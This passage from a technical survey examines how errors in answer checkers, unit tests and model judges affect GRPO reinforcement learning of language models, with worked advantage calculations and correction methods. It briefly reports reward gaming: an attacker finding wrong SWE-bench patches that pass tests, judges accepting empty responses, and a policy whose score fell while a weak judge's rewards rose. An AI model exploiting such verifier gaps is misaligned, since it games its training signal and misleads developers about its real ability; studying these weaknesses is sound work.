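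The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct. Xin quotes it as a false negative rate, but that rate is $\rho^-$, the share of correct responses that the checker rejected, and it can be very different. Four answers to 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If Prime Verifier accepted all 774,000 responses besides the rejected ones and was right each time, $\rho^-$ would be $87/(87+774)$, or about 10%. The real value is probably somewhat higher, since some of those 774,000 responses had no boxed answer or were wrong.

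The most common cause of error on the Big-Math responses was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In Xin's ranking, whitespace and punctuation dominate. The two studies measure different things, since Xin's rewrites cover forms the researcher chose, whereas the Big-Math responses cover forms one model happened to use.

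Rejecting correct responses also removes training signal. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses per problem, and then used language models to re-mark the responses. On average, about 20% of responses were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker, Prime Verifier, found no correct response for about half of the prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. In the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, at least one response was correct, but the checker gave the whole group zeros, so every advantage in it was zero.

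TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to recognise wrongly rejected answers. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects a response, which adds 6% overhead to training. With TinyV, average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points there, but its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average on those three rose by 1.6 points, mainly because of four extra correct answers on a competition set of 83 questions. The training problems were also already known to produce false negatives, so TinyV had more errors to fix than it would in a typical dataset. TinyV can only change a reward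 from 0 to 1, so it cannot remove false positives and may add some. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unreported.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how the program is written, so tests mostly avoid the formatting problems of answer checkers. However, a small set of tests covers only a few of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass every test.

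Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution worked like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line of the function body converts the sorted list back into a set, which doesn't preserve order. In the standard version of Python, small whole numbers in a small set come out in order of their remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to stay sorted, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and moves to the front.

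| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [ ] | [ ] | [ ] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three inputs come from HumanEval and the fourth from the expanded version that Liu and colleagues built. They had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, altered these automatically to make many more, and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the added tests lowered the share of tasks counted as solved by up to 19.3% (relative) with one attempt per task and by up to 28.9% with 100. More attempts give a model more chances to produce a wrong program that passes the original tests.

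The same weakness affects MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems that researchers use for both training and evaluation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 solutions per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and scored them with the original tests, about three per task, and with an expanded set of about 105. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the expanded ones. Like the 38.5% for Big-Math, this is a share of one kind of verdict (here, acceptances), not $\rho^+$. All the errors found were in about a third of the tasks, and such errors repeat, because a wrong program that passes a weak test suite passes it every time.

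Adding tests does not always make the reference more accurate. Zhang audited 2,821 responses that earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the expanded set, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs (uncertainty range 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, programs that failed on inputs the task did not allow, and programs that ran out of time. The 15.30% figure therefore probably overstates how much wrong code the original tests accept.

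#### Wrong references and tests written by models

An error in a reference solution carries over to the tests generated from it. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. In one, a function for validating dates, a missing pair of brackets applied the 30-day limit to every month, so the function rejected 31 December. A test built from that output would fail correct programs and pass those with the same bug. The defect had gone unnoticed because none of HumanEval's own tests included such a date.

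Developers increasingly have language models write the tests, and these tests tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct patches (changes to an existing program). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a study called SWEPatchTest in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the tests that a language model wrote to close known gaps for the audit itself were defective 61.9% of the time because they rejected the reference patch. Developers can catch the most obvious defects by discarding any test that the reference patch fails, but the remaining tests can still require some detail of the reference patch that other correct patches don't share.

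The audit also looked for false positives on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker that could revise its attempts found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. This shows gaps in many test suites, but 28.5% isn't an error rate for ordinary training, because a policy may seldom write the patches that a deliberate attacker finds.

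Formal proof checkers can err even when they have no bugs. Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. A proof of a trivial mistranslation therefore passes.

### Model judges

A model judge can recognize that "one half" and 0.5 are the same without a rule for it, so it avoids many of the false negatives of answer checkers. But anything in the text can influence its verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.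 The judge had higher rates of both errors on these problems, and its Youden's index was about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

Other judges do far better on an easier task. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a problem, its reference answer and a selected final answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. On 114 cases written by the researchers, including changes of notation and off-by-one integers, the model made one error, a false positive. When a judge only compares two short answers, a persuasive but wrong argument has little chance to mislead it. Because the researchers wrote the cases, the 99.1% accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would judge odd answers that a policy might produce after hundreds of training steps.

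Some model-based checkers wrongly reject more often than they wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, had a false positive rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The wrong responses in that test were made by corrupting correct ones, so they may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

When there is no single right answer, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison of one weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. The weak judge's false positives came to 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, while its false negatives came to 6.8% and 4.4%. The panel also consists of model judges, so these figures don't include errors that all the judges share. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite,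 nine leading judges made the same mistakes so often that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, which limits how much a developer gains by adding judges and taking a majority.

Many judges also accept some responses that contain no meaningful content at all.

### Error rates during training

Almost all of these rates come from a fixed set of responses, but during training a checker scores whatever the current policy writes. The HumanEval results show how much this difference can matter. The table counts one program per task from each of three models and treats Liu and colleagues' expanded tests as correct.

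| Model | Passed original tests | Passed expanded tests | Wrong programs | Wrong programs accepted by original tests | $\rho^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 60 | 16 | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 39 | 20 | 51% |

The original tests are the same in every row, yet they accept 8% of CodeGen's wrong programs and 51% of GPT-4's. A weak model often writes programs that fail on almost any input, while a strong model's mistakes are more likely to appear only on rare inputs that a short test suite misses. The share of accepted programs that are wrong varies much less, at 19% for CodeGen, 13% for ChatGPT and 14% for GPT-4, because the stronger models also write many more correct programs. The same tests can therefore look stable or unstable across models, depending on which of the two measures an audit reports.

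These are three separate models, not one policy at three stages of training. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for a model judge without a reference answer. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the responses got stronger. They only hypothesize that judges and checkers with a reference answer decline in the same way, because most of the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning.

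Evidence from training runs is mixed on whether false positives become more common as training proceeds. In a study of medical rubrics that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but there was no such trend under a strong judge. Zhang found no growth in a 400-step training experiment with MBPP's original tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and improved by less than three points on new MBPP problems, so the kinds of mistakes it made had little chance to change.

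Xu and colleagues report that by the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct response for 46.7% to 50.5% of prompts. They suggest that the policy was trying answer formats that the checker couldn't recognise. But these percentages are cumulative, so they would rise even if the error rate stayed constant.

A more direct approach is to estimate the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ during training. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model judge. Suppose a batch has 600 accepted and 400 rejected responses, and the judge overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections. Scaling up by ten gives about 60 false negatives, and if all 600 acceptances are correct, $\rho^-$ is about $60/660$, or 9%. An estimate based on six overturned rejections is noisy, so Cai and colleagues average over recent batches. The judge's errors also affect the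 estimate. If it also overturned 5% of the correct rejections, the estimate would rise to about 11%. Sampling rejections can't reveal false positives, so tracking $\rho^+$ requires re-checking accepted responses as well, with a judge or a larger test suite that doesn't miss the same errors as the first checker.

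## How random reward errors change group-relative advantages

A checker's error rates are measured per response, but GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the effect of a mistake also depends on the group's other rewards. In the simplest case, errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. Random errors shrink the average advantage without changing its sign as long as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ is positive, but they can still give a wrong answer the largest advantage in a single group.

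### The average advantage

A wrong response receives a reward of 1 with probability $\rho^+$. A correct one receives it with probability $1-\rho^-$, which equals $\rho^+ + J$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*.$$

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses to a prompt is correct. In a very large group, the mean observed reward is $\mu = \rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this mean from each reward leaves an average of $J(1-p)$ for correct responses and $-Jp$ for wrong ones. The constant $\rho^+$ cancels because it raises the expected reward of every response equally. The average gap between correct and wrong responses is $J$, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. Dr. GRPO uses these centred rewards as its advantages, so random errors shrink its average advantages by the same factor, $J$, on every prompt.

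GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, $\tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The gap becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\tilde\sigma},$$

compared with $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under a perfect checker. The table works this out for $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, so that $J = 0.7$.

| Share correct | Mean observed reward | Standard deviation | Gap with errors | Gap with a perfect checker | Share of gap left |
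|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.497 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.376 | 1.86 | 3.33 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.444 | 1.58 | 3.33 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.107 | 0.309 | 2.26 | 10.05 | 23% |

Random reward errors shrink GRPO's advantage gap between correct and incorrect responses most on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With a perfect checker, the rewards for such a prompt hardly vary, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and the gap is large. A noisy checker keeps the rewards varying even when every response is wrong. In this example, the standard deviation never falls below 0.3, so the gap never exceeds 2.33. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2026) derives the general factor by which random errors shrink GRPO's expected gradient, $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations under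 the perfect and noisy checkers.

Two checkers with the same $J$ can produce different gaps. Suppose $J$ is 0.7 because the checker rejects 30% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, the gap is 2.74. If the checker instead accepts 30% of wrong responses and never rejects a correct one, the gap is 1.45. On a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, these two values swap. Under GRPO, false positives therefore shrink the gap more than false negatives do on hard prompts, and the reverse is true on easy ones.

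These averages also don't show how many responses get the wrong sign. At 10% success and the error rates in the table, the checker accepts on average 17 of every 100 responses, 8 correct and 9 wrong. GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of +2.21, so more than half of the responses it reinforces are wrong. The average advantage still has the right sign (+1.68 for correct responses, −0.19 for wrong ones) because the checker rejects 90% of wrong responses, and each of those gets −0.45.

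### False positives in a small group

Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. A perfect checker returns eight zeros, and the prompt produces no update. If the checker accepts one response by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, as if the policy had found a rare correct solution. The checker accepts at least one response in $1 - 0.95^8 = 34\%$ of such groups at $\rho^+ = 0.05$, and in 57% at $\rho^+ = 0.1$.

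Groups of eight correct answers have the opposite problem. If exactly one answer is wrongly rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the rest get +0.38. At a false-rejection rate of $\rho^- = 0.2$, 83% of these groups contain at least one wrongly rejected answer.

Because the errors are random, each wrong response in the all-wrong group is equally likely to be rewarded by mistake, and its average advantage is zero. Over many groups, the effects on the policy cancel in expectation, but not exactly, because training visits a prompt a limited number of times and each update changes the policy that generates the next group. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the randomness of small groups to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes a gene more or less common. The typical size of this drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. In an all-wrong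 group, reward errors are its only source. If the checker's mistakes depended on some feature that the policy could repeat, their effects would add up instead of canceling.

### "Rate, not fate"

Rad and colleagues ask whether errors of this kind only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They write an equation for the probability of a wrong answer to one prompt, here called $m$, so that $m = 1-p$:

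$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,m^2(1-m)^2.$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $t$ counts training steps. In the simplest version, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of answering wrongly. The expected update to that parameter is the advantage gap times $m(1-m)$. Converting the change in log-odds to a change in probability multiplies it by $m(1-m)$ again, which explains the squares.

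Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J > 0$, wrong answers become rarer and $m$ falls towards 0.
- If $J = 0$, the average update is zero and only random drift remains.
- If $J < 0$, wrong answers spread until $m$ approaches 1.

A prompt that the policy never solves stays at $m = 1$ in all three cases, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

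The full model divides responses into recurring ways of solving the problem, which changes the speed but not the direction. It also predicts that when $J$ is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct methods, even with a perfect checker.

From the equation, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ affects the rate of learning but not its "fate". They estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. That estimate is exact only when the errors leave the standard deviation of the rewards unchanged, for example when the two error rates are equal and half of the answers are wrong. In general the slowdown changes as the policy improves. Integrating the equation for $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, starting from a policy that is wrong half the time, gives these figures:

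| Target share of wrong answers | Steps needed, relative to a perfect checker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 3.3 times |
| 0.01% | 29 times |

False negatives make the slowdown grow. When nearly every answer is correct, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks towards zero under a perfect checker, but stays near 0.4 under a checker that rejects 20% of correct answers. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to $1/t$, compared with $1/t^2$ under a perfect checker. The decline is also proportional to $1/t^2$ if the checker accepts some wrong answers but never rejects correct ones. For a policy that is already strong, the difference in rate can therefore be large enough to be mistaken for a difference in final accuracy.

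#### The effect of a KL penalty

The equation leaves out the KL penalty, but Mroueh's analysis of GRPO, the source of the formula for binary advantages, includes it. That analysis assumes that each round of training finds the policy with the highest average advantage after subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The success rate then follows a simple rule, written here without a small stabilising constant:

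$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{k-1}(1-p_{k-1})}}.$$

The log-odds of success after round $k$ equal the reference model's log-odds plus the previous round's advantage gap divided by $\beta$. This added term is positive, so the success rate is always higher than the reference model's. Mroueh calls this success amplification.

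El Mansouri and colleagues extend the rule to noisy rewards by replacing the perfect checker's gap with $J/\tilde\sigma$. Amplification still occurs as long as $J$ is positive. But the noisy gap is always smaller, so they conclude that the success rate settles at a strictly lower value than with a perfect checker.

The size of that difference depends on $\beta$. For a reference model that solves a prompt 20% of the time, the success rate at $\beta = 1$ settles at about 68% with a perfect checker and 50% with the noisy one (error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, as before). At $\beta = 0.5$, the figures are nearly 100% and 84%. At $\beta = 0.05$, both are so close to 100% that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Real training doesn't find the best policy in every round, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

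Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result when they add the KL penalty to their equation. The share of wrong answers then settles below the reference model's if $J$ is positive, at the reference model's if $J$ is zero, and above it if $J$ is negative. Noise therefore changes the end point when the KL penalty is fixed, and "rate, not fate" applies only to training without a KL penalty.

### What fixed-budget runs show

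To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They scored each response with unit tests and randomly flipped the results at chosen error rates. Each run lasted two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

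| $J$ | $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change has the predicted sign in every row and is close to zero at $J = 0$. But none of the runs had levelled off after two passes, so they can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final accuracy.

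Of the two runs at $J = 0.3$, the one without false negatives did worse, and the paper presents this as support for its prediction about how quickly errors die out. But that prediction says wrong answers disappear faster without false negatives, which would favour the run that did worse. It also doesn't apply here, because it holds only once nearly all answers are correct, and these models were failing more than 80% of the time. For a prompt with 12.8% success, the same equation gives an advantage gap of 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. The observed order therefore fits the equation, but for a different reason from the one the paper gives.

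Accuracy at $J = -0.1$ collapses faster than the equation predicts. For a single prompt with a starting success rate of 12.8%, the equation predicts that halving the rate would take nearly thirty times as long as the perfect checker needed to add eight points. In the experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero within the same number of steps. Prompts share the model's parameters, so a calculation for one prompt is only a rough guide. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit also contributes. Responses that exceed it automatically get a reward of zero, so if a failing model writes longer answers, false negatives increase and the effective $J$ falls.

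#### Larger losses on mathematics, smaller ones on MBPP

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped individual rewards at random, but on mathematics problems and with Dr. GRPO. For the main experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and flipped the test results of a whole group at once. The table shows results from all three studies. The MBPP scores are the average share of unit tests passed, with a deduction for badly formatted responses, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above them.

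| Study | Model and task | Perfect checker | $J$ of 0.6 or 0.7 | $J$ of 0.3 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 18.6 | 14.6 and 16.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |
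| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 89.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |

At similar values of $J$, the loss ranges from less than one point to almost 13. Model size doesn't explain the range, since Qwen3-4B lost more than Qwen3-0.6B, although on a harder benchmark. For Llama-3.2-3B, the run with more noise scored higher than the run with less. No version of the theory predicts that, so differences of a point or two in these results may be due to chance.

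Plesner and colleagues report intervals for their MBPP results. They averaged each run's scores at two fixed points late in training, then averaged across three to six runs per setting. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

| Share of groups flipped | $J$ | Late score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
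| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

A 20% flip rate lowered the score only slightly on average, but the interval includes a loss of almost three points. The interval for 50% extends beyond any possible score because the four runs varied so much. All the intervals describe variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so they don't include uncertainty about new problems. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best scores were 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

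At $J = 0.4$, the MBPP runs kept about 95% of the improvement from training, while the runs in *Rate or Fate?* kept between 23% and 40% at $J = 0.3$. One likely reason is that the MBPP runs returned to each problem more often. The MBPP training set has only 374 problems, and by the last evaluation each had come up about 33 times, with a fresh random draw of errors each time. Independent errors largely average out over 33 visits, but not over two. The MBPP runs had also come closer to levelling off, where a difference in learning speed matters less. These results support "rate, not fate" for errors that change on every visit. A real checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake on every visit, and Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments don't model such errors.

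### Flipping a whole group and flipping single responses

The MBPP runs also did well because flipping a whole group is a mild form of error. If every reward $r_i$ in a group becomes $1-r_i$, the mean becomes one minus the old mean and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. When this happens to a share $q$ of groups, the average advantage of each response is

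$$(1-q)A_i + q(-A_i) = (1-2q)A_i.$$

When $q = 0.1$, the policy receives the correct update 90% of the time and the opposite update 10% of the time, so the average update is 80% as large as it would be without reward errors.

Whole-group flips differ most from single flips when every response is wrong. A whole-group flip turns eight zeros into eight ones, so the rewards are still equal and the group still produces no update. Flipping each reward independently with probability 0.1 gives some wrong responses higher rewards than others in 57% of these groups, and in 81% of groups of 16, the size used in the MBPP runs.

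Flipping rewards individually also weakens the signal in groups that have one. In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the correct answer should get an advantage of +2.65. If all eight rewards flip together 10% of the time, its average advantage is 2.12. If each reward flips independently with the same probability, the average is 1.86, even though the error rates and $J$ are the same. With independent flips, the checker sometimes rejects the correct answer. Even when the checker accepts the correct answer, it often accepts a wrong one too, which raises the group's mean and reduces the correct answer's advantage.

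Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of results on MBPP, where each problem has three unit tests. They flipped results for either single tests or whole responses, and did so either separately for each response or for the whole group at once. The table shows the final scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
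| All tests, whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests, one response | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test, one response | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both models, errors shared by the group did less harm than errors in single responses. Several settings have only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but their direction matches the algebra.

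A second MBPP experiment shows that the same error rates can affect advantages differently. In the main runs, one random decision per group determined whether to flip every result. Plesner and colleagues then tried two independent decisions per group, one to reject all correct results and one to accept all wrong ones. If both happen, every result flips and the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all rewards in the group are equal and there is no update. With both rates at 0.3, the single decision reverses the advantages in 30% of groups, while the two-decision version reverses them in 9% and makes them zero in 42%. In both versions, the average advantage is 0.4 times its correct value. The two-decision design can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, because swapping their rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

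A response without a proper code block lost 0.25 points, and the flips didn't change that deduction. Even in the harshest setting, with half of the groups flipped and $J$ at zero for the test results, the model could still learn from the reward to produce a code block. This may be why the average best score at 50% flips was 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487, before scores later fell.

Errors from a model judge follow none of these patterns. When Plesner and colleagues had a Qwen3-4B judge predict the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, but the first shows that training that tolerates random flips doesn't necessarily tolerate a weak judge's errors.

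### Clipping and the optimiser

The factor $1-2q$ applies to the gradient before clipping, so it holds at the first update on a batch but can fail after several.

Suppose a token's ratio has risen to 1.4 and the upper clipping bound is 1.28. If the advantage is positive, clipping makes the objective constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If an error flips the advantage to negative, the upper bound doesn't apply and the full gradient lowers the token's probability, so the correct and flipped updates no longer cancel. Plesner and colleagues show that clipping adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards the allowed range. At a flip rate of 50%, the average update is zero inside the range and moves the ratio back towards it outside. Errors then keep the policy closer to the version that generated the responses.

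Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on their equation when steps are very small. El Mansouri and colleagues tested whether clipping could protect against reward errors and found that it steadies the updates but does not remove the bias.

A smaller gradient also doesn't necessarily produce a smaller update, because Adam, the optimiser used in the MBPP runs, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's gradient size. If errors only multiplied every gradient by 0.7, Adam would largely undo the reduction. In real runs, errors also add random variation to the gradients, so a smaller share of each update points in a useful direction, and a larger learning rate can't fix that.

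### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a training system can try to undo their effect. Inverting the formula for the expected reward gives what Cai and colleagues call the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, $J = 0.7$, so an observed reward of 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$ and an observed reward of 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$. A correct response then receives $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. The correction makes the averages right but increases variation, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every remaining error. If both rates were 0.45, $J$ would be 0.1 and the two values would be 5.5 and −4.5.

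GRPO cancels this correction. Suppose the checker accepts two of eight responses. The corrected rewards are two 1.29s and six −0.14s, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. An accepted response gets $(1.29-0.21)/0.62 = +1.73$ and a rejected one gets −0.58, the same as before the correction. Subtracting a constant from every reward shifts the mean by the same amount, and dividing every reward by $J$ also divides the standard deviation by $J$. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both point this out and change the later steps of the calculation.

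#### Noise-corrected GRPO

The method in El Mansouri and colleagues keeps the backward correction but replaces the standard deviation in the denominator. It starts from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that the checker's errors account for:

$$Z = \widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean corrected reward. GRPO then divides by $\sqrt{Z}$. In a very large group with 10% correct responses, the variance of the corrected rewards is 0.288 and the errors account for 0.198. That leaves 0.09, exactly the variance under a perfect checker, and restores the gap of 3.33.

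In a group of eight, $Z$ is a noisy estimate. If the checker accepts one response, the formula gives $Z = 0.066$, and the accepted response gets an advantage of +4.85, compared with +2.65 under plain GRPO. If all eight responses are actually wrong, the accepted one is a false positive, and the correction nearly doubles the error in its advantage. If the checker accepts seven of the eight, $Z$ is negative. The method replaces negative values with a small positive floor, so the size of the update depends on the floor the developer chose.

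Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to using a larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels the change in learning rate, but the weaker penalty remains. A fair test would therefore also compare the corrected run with an uncorrected run that uses a smaller $\beta$.

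Correcting Dr. GRPO for random reward flips raised accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 69.4% to 71.2% at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and from 62.2% to 68.3% at 0.3 and 0.4. On MATH, Qwen3-4B rose from 39.5% to 45.2% at the lower error rates. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A more effective balance between the reward and the KL penalty would also explain the result.

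They also tried the method on learned reward models, turning each score into a yes or no. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Policy and algorithm | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
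| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 75.2% |

On the programming benchmark APPS, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

One control casts doubt on the two GRPO gains. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the backward correction and the ordinary standard deviation. By their own algebra, this should produce the same updates as no correction, yet with the first reward model it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. The 3.7-point drop therefore more likely reflects chance variation between runs, though they read it as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. Both GRPO gains in the table are smaller than this drop.

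#### The forward correction

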